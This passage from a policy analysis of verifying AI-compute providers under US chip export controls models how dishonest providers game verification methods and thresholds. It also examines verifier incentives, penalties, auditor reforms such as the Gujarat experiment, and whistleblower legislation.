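With a benefit of 10 and costs of 4 and 16, that share is one half. A regulator that waits can learn about costs by watching the banks, but banks that guess wrong waste money or have to make expensive changes later.

Waiting to set requirements works better with many small banks than with one large one. A large bank can deliberately do too little, knowing that the regulator will hesitate to order costly changes later. A dominant chip maker could do the same. Suppose location security is worth $10 million to the public and would cost the company $6 million to design into a chip, or $14 million to add after production. Requiring it in advance would gain society $4 million. A regulator that waited to see what was "feasible and appropriate", the wording of the Chip Security Act, would find a chip without the feature and have no good reason to require it, because adding it would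 then cost more than it was worth.

Kotowski and colleagues conclude that rules are immune to this kind of posturing. Rules can still be gamed in ways the model leaves out, since it assumes perfect enforcement and excludes companies that rearrange their affairs to escape a rule. Clear requirements help honest companies comply, but a dishonest provider can also learn from them exactly what it has to fake. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the method and keeping the sample secret. For example, Tanjung can know that an inspector will look for 59 chips, as long as it doesn't know which ones.

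### Choosing and combining methods

Suppose Tanjung Compute claims that no company in China directs it, and the claim is false. A verifier could use any of three methods, each with an invented rate of passing false claims:

- a contract audit, in which an accountant reads the loan agreements, customer contracts and bank statements (2 per cent)
- an ownership trace through registers and company accounts (5 per cent)
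- a signed declaration with a register extract attached (20 per cent)

If Tanjung may choose the method, it will choose the declaration, so the risk is 20 per cent. The two better methods on the list make no difference to a dishonest provider. The risk is even higher if Tanjung can try all three in turn until it passes one:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.255,

or about 26 per cent. If the verifier draws one method at random, the risk is the average of the three rates, 9 per cent. But Tanjung must not be able to withdraw and apply again after an unlucky draw, or it will keep applying until the declaration comes up.

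Requiring more than one method reduces the risk much further if the methods fail independently. If Tanjung chooses two, it will choose the ownership trace and the declaration, and a false claim will pass both 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent of the time. If it must pass all three, a false claim will succeed 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02 per cent of the time, or once in 5,000.

Suppose an open-ended clause also lets Tanjung offer a letter from its own lawyer, a method that passes false claims 40 per cent of the time. If Tanjung can choose any one method, the risk of a false claim passing doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. If it must choose two, the risk rises from 1 to 8 per cent. A weak method is dangerous mainly when it can replace a better one. If the letter were required in addition to the other three methods, it would do no harm, because Tanjung would have to pass all four.

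*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI models in use, describes the same asymmetry. An attacker can pick the vendor with the weakest protection, while a regulator can require every vendor to match the strongest. Most of the survey's ratings assume that this requirement is in place, so they describe what the tools could achieve rather than the protection an attacker would face today.

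### When methods fail together

Multiplying the rates is correct only if a verifier fooled by one method is no more likely to be fooled by the next. That is often untrue of company checks. Suppose a Shanghai group secretly owns the Singapore company that lent Tanjung its money, and someone has filed a false register entry naming a local businessman as the lender's shareholder. That entry can defeat all three methods, because the accountant consults the register to find out who is behind the loan, the person tracing the owners also uses the register, and Tanjung attaches an extract from it to its declaration.

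If 1 per cent of dishonest providers have such an entry, at least 1 per cent of false claims will pass even when the verifier requires all three methods. If each method's overall failure rate stays the same and the remaining failures are independent, the total is 1.01 per cent, about 50 times the figure from simple multiplication. In the worst case, every false claim that passes the contract audit also passes the ownership trace and the declaration, so those two methods add nothing and the risk is 2 per cent.

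Adding a legal entity identifier wouldn't solve this, because the identifier depends on the same register. The verifier would do better to ask the lender's bank where the money came from, or to check who logs in to Tanjung's machines. Forging a register entry doesn't change bank transfers or login records, although a careful evader might falsify those too.

### The price of strictness

Suppose each of the three methods also wrongly rejects 3 per cent of honest providers. An honest provider that must pass all three has a

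1 − 0.97³ = 0.087

chance of failing at least one, or about 8.7 per cent. This assumes independent mistakes. If the same untidy records cause every wrong rejection, the figure could be as low as 3 per cent.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this trade-off in organisations that decide which projects to accept. In a hierarchy, a project must win approval at every level. In a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough, and in a committee a project needs a set number of votes. Requiring all three methods is like a hierarchy, and letting Tanjung try each in turn is like a polyarchy. A verifier could also act like a committee and accept any provider that passes two of the three.

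The table compares these arrangements. Its middle column assumes that 1 per cent of dishonest providers have a false register entry that fools every method.

| What the provider must pass | False claims that pass, independent failures | False claims that pass, with a shared cause | Honest providers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method of its choice | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| One method drawn at random | 9% | 9% | 3% |
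| Two methods chosen in advance | 1% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Any two of the three | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| The contract audit and either of the others | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| All three | 0.02% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

If the three methods fail independently, requiring all three instead of any two cuts the number of false claims accepted by a factor of about 73. If their failures share a cause, requiring all three only halves that number, yet it still rejects 33 times as many honest providers (86 of 980, instead of about 3). A regulator should therefore check whether the existing methods rely on the same document before adding another.

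Extra checks also cost money, which Sah and Stiglitz weigh against the gain from better decisions. Accepting any two of three methods costs less than always running all three, because the verifier needs the third only when the first two disagree. With these rates, that happens with about 6 per cent of honest providers. Sah (1991) compares organisations with engineered systems. Mathematically, unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system only if there are infinitely many of them, which would make the cost infinite.

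### Four kinds of gaming

A provider can choose the easiest method, find the most lenient verifier, keep just below a threshold or change the facts after passing. How well each kind of rule resists depends on its design:

| Gaming | Closed list | Open-ended clause | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the weakest method | Partly exposed: the weakest listed method sets the risk, unless the list requires several | Exposed: the provider can offer a method that nobody has tested, though a regulator may reject it later | Well protected: everyone must pass a strong method, and new ones need published evidence |
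| Choosing the most lenient verifier | Partly exposed: two people counting chips should agree, but two people judging a loan may not | Exposed: each verifier decides what is good enough | Partly exposed: random re-checks find lenient verifiers, but only after they have passed some false claims |
| Staying just under a threshold | Exposed: the fixed number shows the provider where to stop | Partly exposed if officials can judge the purpose of an arrangement, fully exposed if only the method is open | Partly exposed: early reporting helps, but the number remains |
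| Changing the facts after the check | Exposed, unless the list says when to repeat the check | Partly exposed: the verifier must act on what it learns, but may not look | Partly exposed: expiry dates and re-checks shorten the time available |

A provider can benefit from shopping for a verifier even if no verifier is lenient. If ten equally careful verifiers each pass 5 per cent of false claims, and do so independently, a provider that takes a false claim to all ten has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. Ansari describes a similar problem with cloud customers, who can divide their work among several providers after one refuses them. A shared record of refusals would reduce the number of useful attempts. The regulator could also assign the verifier, so that the provider couldn't look for a careless one.

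The US chip limits show how companies and regulators adapt to a threshold. The October 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. These chips were legal but defeated much of the limits' purpose. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced connection speed with performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the change was meant to prevent workarounds such as combining many smaller chips.

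The 2023 limits control a chip at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP if its density is at least 5.92. A chip with 4,790 TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres is just below the first limit, but it is still controlled because its density is 5.99. Making the chip slightly larger would bring its density below 5.92, but a second set of limits covers chips between 2,400 and 4,800 TPP with a density of at least 1.6. The designer would have to spread the same performance over almost 3,000 square millimetres to escape both sets of limits, which is about three and a half times the area of the largest piece of silicon that a standard lithography machine can print.

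Even so, both sets of limits start at 1,600 TPP. A chip with 1,590 TPP falls outside them at any density, and a buyer could combine four to get 6,360. The density limit makes this workaround more expensive but doesn't end it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a further safeguard, a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the density threshold but "contravene the original intention of the rule". The number settles most cases, but companies may have to notify the government before exporting gray-zone chips, and the government can restrict them later.

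The remote access rule of November 2026 fixes the threshold but leaves the method open, which does little to stop a customer from renting slightly less than the threshold. The rule also requires authorisation when a data centre's use changes. This is better protection against changes after the sale, if anyone reports or notices them.

### What a mixed rule needs

A mixed rule could require the contract audit from everyone, plus either the ownership trace or the declaration. In the example, 0.5 per cent of false claims would pass. If the regulator mistakenly approved the lawyer's letter as another alternative, the figure would rise to 1.1 per cent rather than 40 per cent. It could never exceed the contract audit's 2 per cent, even if all the methods had the same weakness. This required minimum is therefore the best protection against a provider that chooses its method. The regulator still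 needs an equivalent for providers that cannot meet it, such as an auditor with a security clearance for a military site.

The regulator can admit new methods if published evidence shows that they give equal assurance. The certificate industry's "any other method" clause, since deleted, set a similar standard, but certificate authorities applied it themselves. An independent laboratory could instead ask skilled people to invent false claims and count how many the method accepts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method accepts no more than 5 per cent of such claims, the laboratory needs to test 59 with none accepted, or 93 with one accepted. For a limit of 2 per cent, it needs to test 149 with none accepted.

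These tests mean little unless the testers try hard to deceive the method. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training in cloud data with 95 per cent accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. *Beyond Training* rates thirteen of twenty mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a service operator with the resources of a state. Approval of a method should therefore state which kind of opponent it has defeated.

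Equal assurance is an imperfect test for a second method because it ignores whether both methods miss the same false claims. Suppose the contract audit passes 2 per cent of false claims and a new method passes exactly the same ones. Using both still lets through 2 per cent. A declaration that passes 20 per cent of false claims, independently of the audit, would reduce the figure to 0.4 per cent. The laboratory should therefore publish which false claims passed as well as how many. It should also compare each new method with a fixed benchmark, because a series of methods that are each slightly worse than the last could gradually lower the standard.

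Expiry dates are useful both for methods and for individual results. If approval of a method lasts two years, someone has to show that it still works, and a method with a known weakness is less likely to stay on the list for a decade. But if reviews fall behind, the regulator has to choose between dropping a sound method and renewing one that nobody has retested. A similar backlog led the US government to extend the temporary status of chip designers in 2026. For individual results, a shorter validity period limits the damage from later changes. If ownership changes at a random time between annual checks, the change goes unnoticed for six months on average, compared with six weeks if checks are quarterly.

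Some weaknesses need action before an expiry date. Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries as high risk after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A mixed rule could give a named official similar power to suspend a verification method at once, with published reasons and a full review within, say, 60 days. The mixed rule also has to cover sales in progress. WilmerHale notes that the November rule let shipments already on their way continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Such a grace period is reasonable when policy changes, but risky when a verification method has failed, because a dishonest buyer would rush to use it.

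Random re-checks address lenient verifiers and changes made after verification, the two kinds of gaming that a better list does least to prevent. If the regulator re-checks 10 per cent of providers each quarter, 43 per cent will go two years without a visit. At 25 per cent a quarter, only 10 per cent will. The regulator should use a different verifier and, where possible, a different method, since a forged document may fool the same method again. Re-checks also help the regulator compare verifiers. If a verifier has wrongly passed a tenth of its clients, a random sample of 29 clients has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that should have failed. The main limit is labour. Ansari considers physical inspection usable now but says it can't provide continuous monitoring.

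A rule requiring providers to report changes should list the events that matter, such as a new parent company, a lender that gains the right to choose customers, or a tenant that takes over most of the chips. A dishonest provider probably won't report them, but if a re-check finds an unreported change, the regulator can penalize the provider for not reporting it without proving why it didn't. The list also helps honest providers know when they need a new check, which they may not learn from an annual form.

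### What a mixed rule still misses

Even frequent re-checks may come too late. If a restricted customer needs 800 chips for 60 days, it could start work the day after a quarterly check and finish before the next one. The regulator could then punish the provider, but it couldn't take back the trained model. Continuous records of who uses the machines would help more than another check, if someone other than the provider can confirm them.

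Governments can also issue genuine documents that contain false information, which would defeat several methods at once. For chip security, Ansari suggests making evasion cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and making sure that a government's tampering leaves evidence. The same aims would suit a mixed rule, since no combination of documents can guarantee the truth when the state that issues them is part of the deception.

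The most practical gap is that a customer can divide its work among unconnected providers. The November threshold applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a Shanghai developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers without any of them reaching it. Each would supply 11,082,400 TPP, giving the developer 55,412,000 in total. All five providers could pass every check honestly, unless the sites shared work closely enough to count as linked. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

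A lower reporting threshold would make this harder. If providers had to report every restricted customer that rented more than 3,000,000 TPP, the regulator could add up the five reports and see 3,500 chips going to one developer. To avoid being reported, the developer would have to rent no more than 189 H100s from each provider, which would require at least 19 providers. It could also rent through companies with different names, and the regulator would then have to trace who owns and controls the customers before adding up their chips.

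## What verifiers gain and lose by being strict

A chip seller that discovers its customer is a front for a Shanghai company has to give up the sale. Most verifiers of compute providers also lose something by refusing, because they earn money from the provider or want its investment. Each weighs what it would lose by approving a dishonest provider (a wrong pass) against what it would lose by turning away an honest one (a wrong refusal).

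### What each verifier stands to lose

| Verifier | What it can see | Who pays it | Cost of a wrong pass | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Its own sales and what buyers disclose | Server makers and providers | Penalties, tighter laws | Profit on the sale, unless someone else buys the chips |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, payer, delivery address | Provider or distributor | Penalties, loss of chip supplies | A small margin on a large order |
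| Landlord | Power use, visitors, who pays the rent | Provider, as tenant | Liability, a tenant that vanishes | Rent until another tenant arrives |
| Cloud operator | Accounts, usage, payments | Customer | Penalties, loss of future chips | Rental income |
| Paid auditor | Contracts, accounts and chips that the client shows it | Usually the provider | Lawsuits, loss of its licence | This fee and later ones |
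| Host (importing) government | Company, customs, tax and police records | Taxpayers, including data centres | US restrictions on the whole country | Investment and jobs |
| Exporting government | Licences, sellers' reports, intelligence | Taxpayers, sometimes a share of sales | Restricted users gain computing power | Exports and influence |

The chip seller and the provider both want the sale, and the seller sees little of what happens to the chips afterwards. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang told senators chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that companies profit from every chip wherever it ends up. It quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

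The fund also cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Nvidia's revenue in roughly the same year was about $130 billion, so on that estimate smuggling accounted for at most about 5 per cent of it. Nvidia as a whole has more to lose from a hostile government than from giving up those sales, but the reverse may be true for a regional sales team with a few large buyers. Refusing a customer also costs less when chips are scarce, because someone else will buy them.

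Server makers earn thin margins on very large orders. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plot to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a Californian supplier on behalf of a Thai firm. If the supplier's margin was 8 per cent, refusing that order would have cost it $13.6 million.

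A data centre landlord that rents out 10 megawatts at $150 per kilowatt a month earns $18 million a year. It wants the tenant to stay, so its interests diverge from a dishonest provider's once the servers look likely to be moved out. It loses little by refusing a tenant if another is waiting, as when Bridge Data Centres gave Zenlayer the capacity it had earmarked for Megaspeed. A cloud operator can accept a customer it has doubts about, watch what the customer does and cut it off later, but if that is the operator's only customer, cutting it off would close the business.

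Host governments want the investment, and a strict inspection may send the next data centre to a neighbouring country. The November rule's licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries gave those governments a reason to be stricter. Honest providers there are now subject to these requirements because of smuggling by others. Singapore, whose reputation as a trading hub is at stake, has barred Megaspeed's former chief executive from returning and agreed to continue discussions with Washington, according to Mint.

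The exporting government has mixed interests too. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that President Trump said 25 per cent of the value of H200 sales to China would go to the United States. Approving the sale of a $30,000 chip would therefore bring in $7,500. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Departments can also disagree about how strict to be. Mint reports that the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

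### When it pays to pass a doubtful client

A verifier that cares only about money will pass a client it believes to be dishonest when

B > p × F

Here B is the profit the verifier would lose by refusing to pass the client, p is the chance that someone discovers a wrong pass, and F is the penalty. If B is $2 million and p is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $2 million / 0.05 = $40 million to deter the verifier. If the verifier thinks the client is as likely to be honest as dishonest, the penalty must exceed $80 million, because half the time there would be no wrong pass to discover.

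Reputation changes how large the penalty must be. If discovery would also drive away other customers worth $15 million in profit, a penalty above $25 million is enough. But dishonest clients look for lenient verifiers, so a reputation for leniency can also be valuable. If it brings in another $1 million of business, the verifier must stand to lose more than $60 million in total, including that $15 million, so the penalty has to exceed $45 million.

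Repeat business matters most when nobody checks again. Suppose the client brings in $2 million a year for five years. If the verifier runs the 5 per cent risk of discovery only once, it has $10 million at stake, and the penalty must exceed $200 million to outweigh that. If it runs the risk every year, and discovery ends the business, the penalty need only exceed $40 million.

A verifier also can't pay more than it has, so a $40 million penalty deters an auditing firm with $5 million in assets no more than a $5 million penalty would. If leniency is worth $2 million in business to the firm, the expected penalty exceeds that gain only when the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent.

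US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful export or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. On a large sale, the maximum fine would deter a seller only if the chance of discovery were more than half the seller's profit margin. That threshold is 4 per cent for a server maker with an 8 per cent margin and 35 per cent for a chip company with a 70 per cent margin. The chip company may owe nothing if its own sale to the server maker was lawful.

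Typical fines are far below these levels. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports $108 million in civil penalties from 53 cases in the 2025 fiscal year. One case, against the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million. The other 52 averaged about $250,000, and a 5 per cent chance of paying that amount is an expected loss of $12,500. These cases cover all kinds of controlled goods, and the figures leave out prison sentences and orders that bar a company from exporting.

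Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports his claim that this has changed, and civil and criminal penalties did rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But Kessler said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement staff. Without the additional staff, penalties may keep growing while violators' chance of being caught stays low.

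The model leaves out the motives of individual employees. A salesperson may earn a commission on a sale for which shareholders will pay the penalty years later, while a compliance officer may refuse the sale out of conscience or fear of prison. The model also treats the chance of discovery as fixed. If the penalty depends on what the verifier knew, the verifier can protect itself by asking fewer questions, which is why the November rule presumes knowledge when a customer's answers are inadequate.

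Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed partly fits the model. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget. Nvidia didn't stop selling until June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department requested its sales records. That request would have made discovery seem much more likely. But Megaspeed had also blocked inspections, which may have contributed to the decision.

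### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that pay affects what verifiers report comes from audits of factory pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator.

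Gujarat's existing safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

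Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories for two years and randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost with a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced repeat visits to check 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

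Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often giving a reading just below the limit that was less likely to attract attention. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution varies between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

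Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from random assignment.

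Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, they would reward a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher pay and still take bribes. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

### Paying, assigning and re-checking data centre auditors

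Central payment would be easy to apply to firms that audit data centres. Providers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could hire the auditors. At $100,000 an audit, visiting Malaysia's 55 operating data centres once a year would cost $5.5 million, or about $4 per kilowatt of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. At the rent assumed earlier, a tenant pays $1,800 a year per kilowatt. But a fund can't make a chip seller independent, because the seller's income comes from the sale itself. The seller would have to accept a report from an auditor that someone else chose.

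Assigning auditors at random would stop providers from choosing lenient ones, but few firms understand both AI servers and the loan agreements that finance them. Some sites would require security clearances, and some auditors would have conflicts of interest because they advise a competitor. If five firms shared Malaysia's 55 sites, each would audit 11, and re-checking 20 per cent would produce only about two repeat visits per firm a year. In Gujarat, each audit gave readings for several pollutants, which made it easier to measure an auditor's accuracy. A repeat visit to a data hall could partly make up for the small number of visits by checking many serial numbers.

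A second count of chips can be more reliable than a second pollution reading, because emissions change from day to day while serial numbers stay the same. If repeat visits cover 20 per cent of audits and catch nine in ten of the wrong passes they check, a wrong pass has an 18 per cent chance of being discovered. In the $2 million example, this lowers the penalty needed to deter the auditor from $40 million to about $11 million. But the chips must stay in place between the two visits, or the second inspector may blame the first for chips that were shipped out after the first visit.

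Judgments about control are harder to re-check because two careful accountants may read the same loan agreement differently. Cutting the first one's pay because the second disagreed could teach auditors to give the most common answer. Paying for accuracy would work better for chip counts and missing documents.

The largest difference is in enforcement. Gujarat's regulator had power over both the factories and the auditors, and could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. An American agency concerned about a data hall in Johor owned by a Singapore company can restrict future supplies and penalise exporters, but it needs local help to enter the building. The auditors could also face more pressure. Factory owners in Gujarat were usually trying to save money on pollution control, whereas a government that wants the chips might offer an auditor much more than the fee, or threaten the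 auditor's family.

### Certificate authorities that lost browsers' trust

Certificate authorities earn fees from applicants, but browser makers don't depend on those fees, and browser users suffer when an authority issues a false certificate. An authority's certificates are nearly useless to anyone with a public website once browsers reject them.

In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a certificate authority, had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an outdated signature method. WoSign had also concealed that it had bought another authority, StartCom. Mozilla and Google stopped trusting new certificates from both, and StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018. Mozilla also refused further audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign, so the paid auditor lost business too.

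Browser makers were more patient with Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2017 Google's engineers said Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates without adequate checks. Symantec said 127 certificates were faulty. Rejecting all of Symantec's old certificates at once would have disrupted a large part of the web, so Google phased out trust in them, finishing in October 2018. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. In 2024 Google announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another authority, after repeated compliance failures, and Entrust sold its public certificate business the next year.

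These cases show that an authority can lose its business even when its customers are satisfied. They don't prove that applicants' fees caused the failures, some of which came from poor supervision or slow repairs. Outsiders were also fairly likely to discover failures, because they could examine the certificates. No one has comparable power over verifiers of compute providers. BIS could refuse reports from an auditor it no longer trusted, but it could hardly stop accepting Nvidia's checks without disrupting most of the market.

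### Liability, published error rates and informants

Liability works best against verifiers with enough money to pay. A regulator could require a small auditing firm to carry $40 million of insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to examine the firm's methods before covering it. But making verifiers pay for every provider they wrongly pass would encourage them to refuse honest ones. A fairer rule would hold verifiers liable only for checks they skipped or evidence they ignored.

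Publishing error rates could help lenders and chip sellers choose which auditors to trust. A dishonest provider could also use the rates to find the auditor that is easiest to fool, so publishing them is safest when providers can't choose their own auditor. The rates may also be unreliable. If repeat checks find two wrong passes among 20 clients, the auditor's observed error rate is 10 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 per cent. The regulator would need several years of results before removing an auditor because of its error rate alone.

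Informants can reveal things that an inspector would probably miss, such as a secret promise to hand over shares or a plan to remove the chips after a visit. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of any fine it collects as a result. The reward would be $4 million to $12 million on a $40 million fine, but at most $75,000 on a $250,000 fine, which may not be worth losing a career for. A shell company with no assets would pay no fine, so the informant would get no reward.

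The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, and people who aren't US citizens could receive rewards. A worker fired for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but only in an American court, which may be little use to an engineer employed by a Malaysian company in Johor.

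The bill limits rewards for some of the people who know most about violations. An employee of a firm that does compliance work or internal audits for the violator generally couldn't receive a reward for information obtained in that job. Exceptions apply if the employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The employee could also qualify 120 days after reporting the problem internally. This delay gives the company a chance to correct an honest mistake, but a dishonest company could use it to move a large number of chips.

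The bill's sponsors modelled it on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme for informants on financial crime, which had awarded more than $2 billion by late 2024. The programme shows that large rewards attract useful reports, though many of its targets are companies with substantial assets in the United States. BIS would also need enough investigators to follow up the new reports.

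The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026. The House then held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a House version, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, but Eastland does not list the informant bill among them. The informant bill, like those three, will lapse if it isn't law by 3 January 2027.

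### The sellers' reply

Jensen Huang argued in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. A seller can't demand a customer's bank records, search a building or question people under oath. It also can't see a contract between two of its customers' customers unless one of them shares it.

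This is a good reason not to blame sellers for every chip that reaches China. But a seller can refuse a customer without the proof a prosecutor would need. It can also make inspection rights a condition of sale. A seller that can't open a locked hall can still stop supplying the company that locked it, as Nvidia says it did with Megaspeed.

Huang also announced a board committee on national security and export controls and two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Nvidia probably had controls suited to a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The new staff are more likely to be effective if they can stop a sale and their pay doesn't depend on revenue.

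Sellers and their supporters also warn that strict controls drive customers elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under US arms export rules. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He fears the chip bills will have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

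The satellite example is a fair warning, but those buyers were avoiding a whole licensing system. Huawei's growth in China is weaker evidence about verification, because US rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China however well sellers check their customers. Stronger evidence would be honest buyers in Malaysia or Brazil choosing Huawei because an American seller's checks took too long. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects verification to help American sellers keep or gain customers, because reliable location checks could let the US government approve exports to countries it would otherwise restrict.

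A seller that is stricter than its competitors risks losing customers to them. Rules that apply to every seller of American chips largely remove that disadvantage, but they don't stop a customer from buying Chinese chips instead. The remaining risk depends on how good those chips are and how many Huawei can spare for export.

### How the form of the rule changes these incentives

Under a closed list, a verifier that carries out every step has little to fear if the client turns out to be dishonest, so it has no financial reason to follow up a suspicion that the list doesn't cover. Skipping a step is riskier, because an auditor can spot the gap by reading the file. If skipping a step saves $50,000 and an audit finds the gap 60 per cent of the time, a penalty of about $83,000 is enough to deter it.

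This may help explain why chip foundries apparently kept following their closed list when its enforcement was in doubt. The US government introduced the list after the Chinese company Sophgo ordered chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC that were really for Huawei. The government's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left foundries unsure what still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, nonetheless believed they had generally complied. This is the view of one supporter of the list, and foundries may also have feared that enforcement would resume.

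An open-ended clause gives the verifier a reason to look beyond a checklist only if the verifier expects someone to examine its judgement later. When enforcement is rare, a seller that accepts a signed declaration wins business from one that asks for contracts and bank records, and the less careful seller will probably never have to defend its choice. If the chips do turn up in China, the seller's checks will look worse in hindsight. Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" after months of reporting on Megaspeed. He may be right, but a seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing false documents could face the same accusation.

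Heavy penalties can make sellers too strict with small customers and still too lenient with large ones. Suppose the penalty for wrongly approving a front is $40 million and officials discover half of these errors. If a small new provider has a 2 per cent chance of being a front, selling to it carries an expected penalty of 0.02 × 0.5 × $40 million = $400,000. The seller refuses if the sale would earn only $200,000. Selling to a large provider with a 20 per cent chance of being a front carries an expected penalty of $4 million, but the seller accepts if the sale would earn $5 million. Fines that rise with the value of the sale reduce this bias.

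A mixed rule could also protect a seller that completed the required steps, unless it had evidence that contradicted the result, such as an email from the landlord saying the servers had been removed. The seller would know in advance what it had to do, and an honest provider with unusual finances would be less likely to lose its order.
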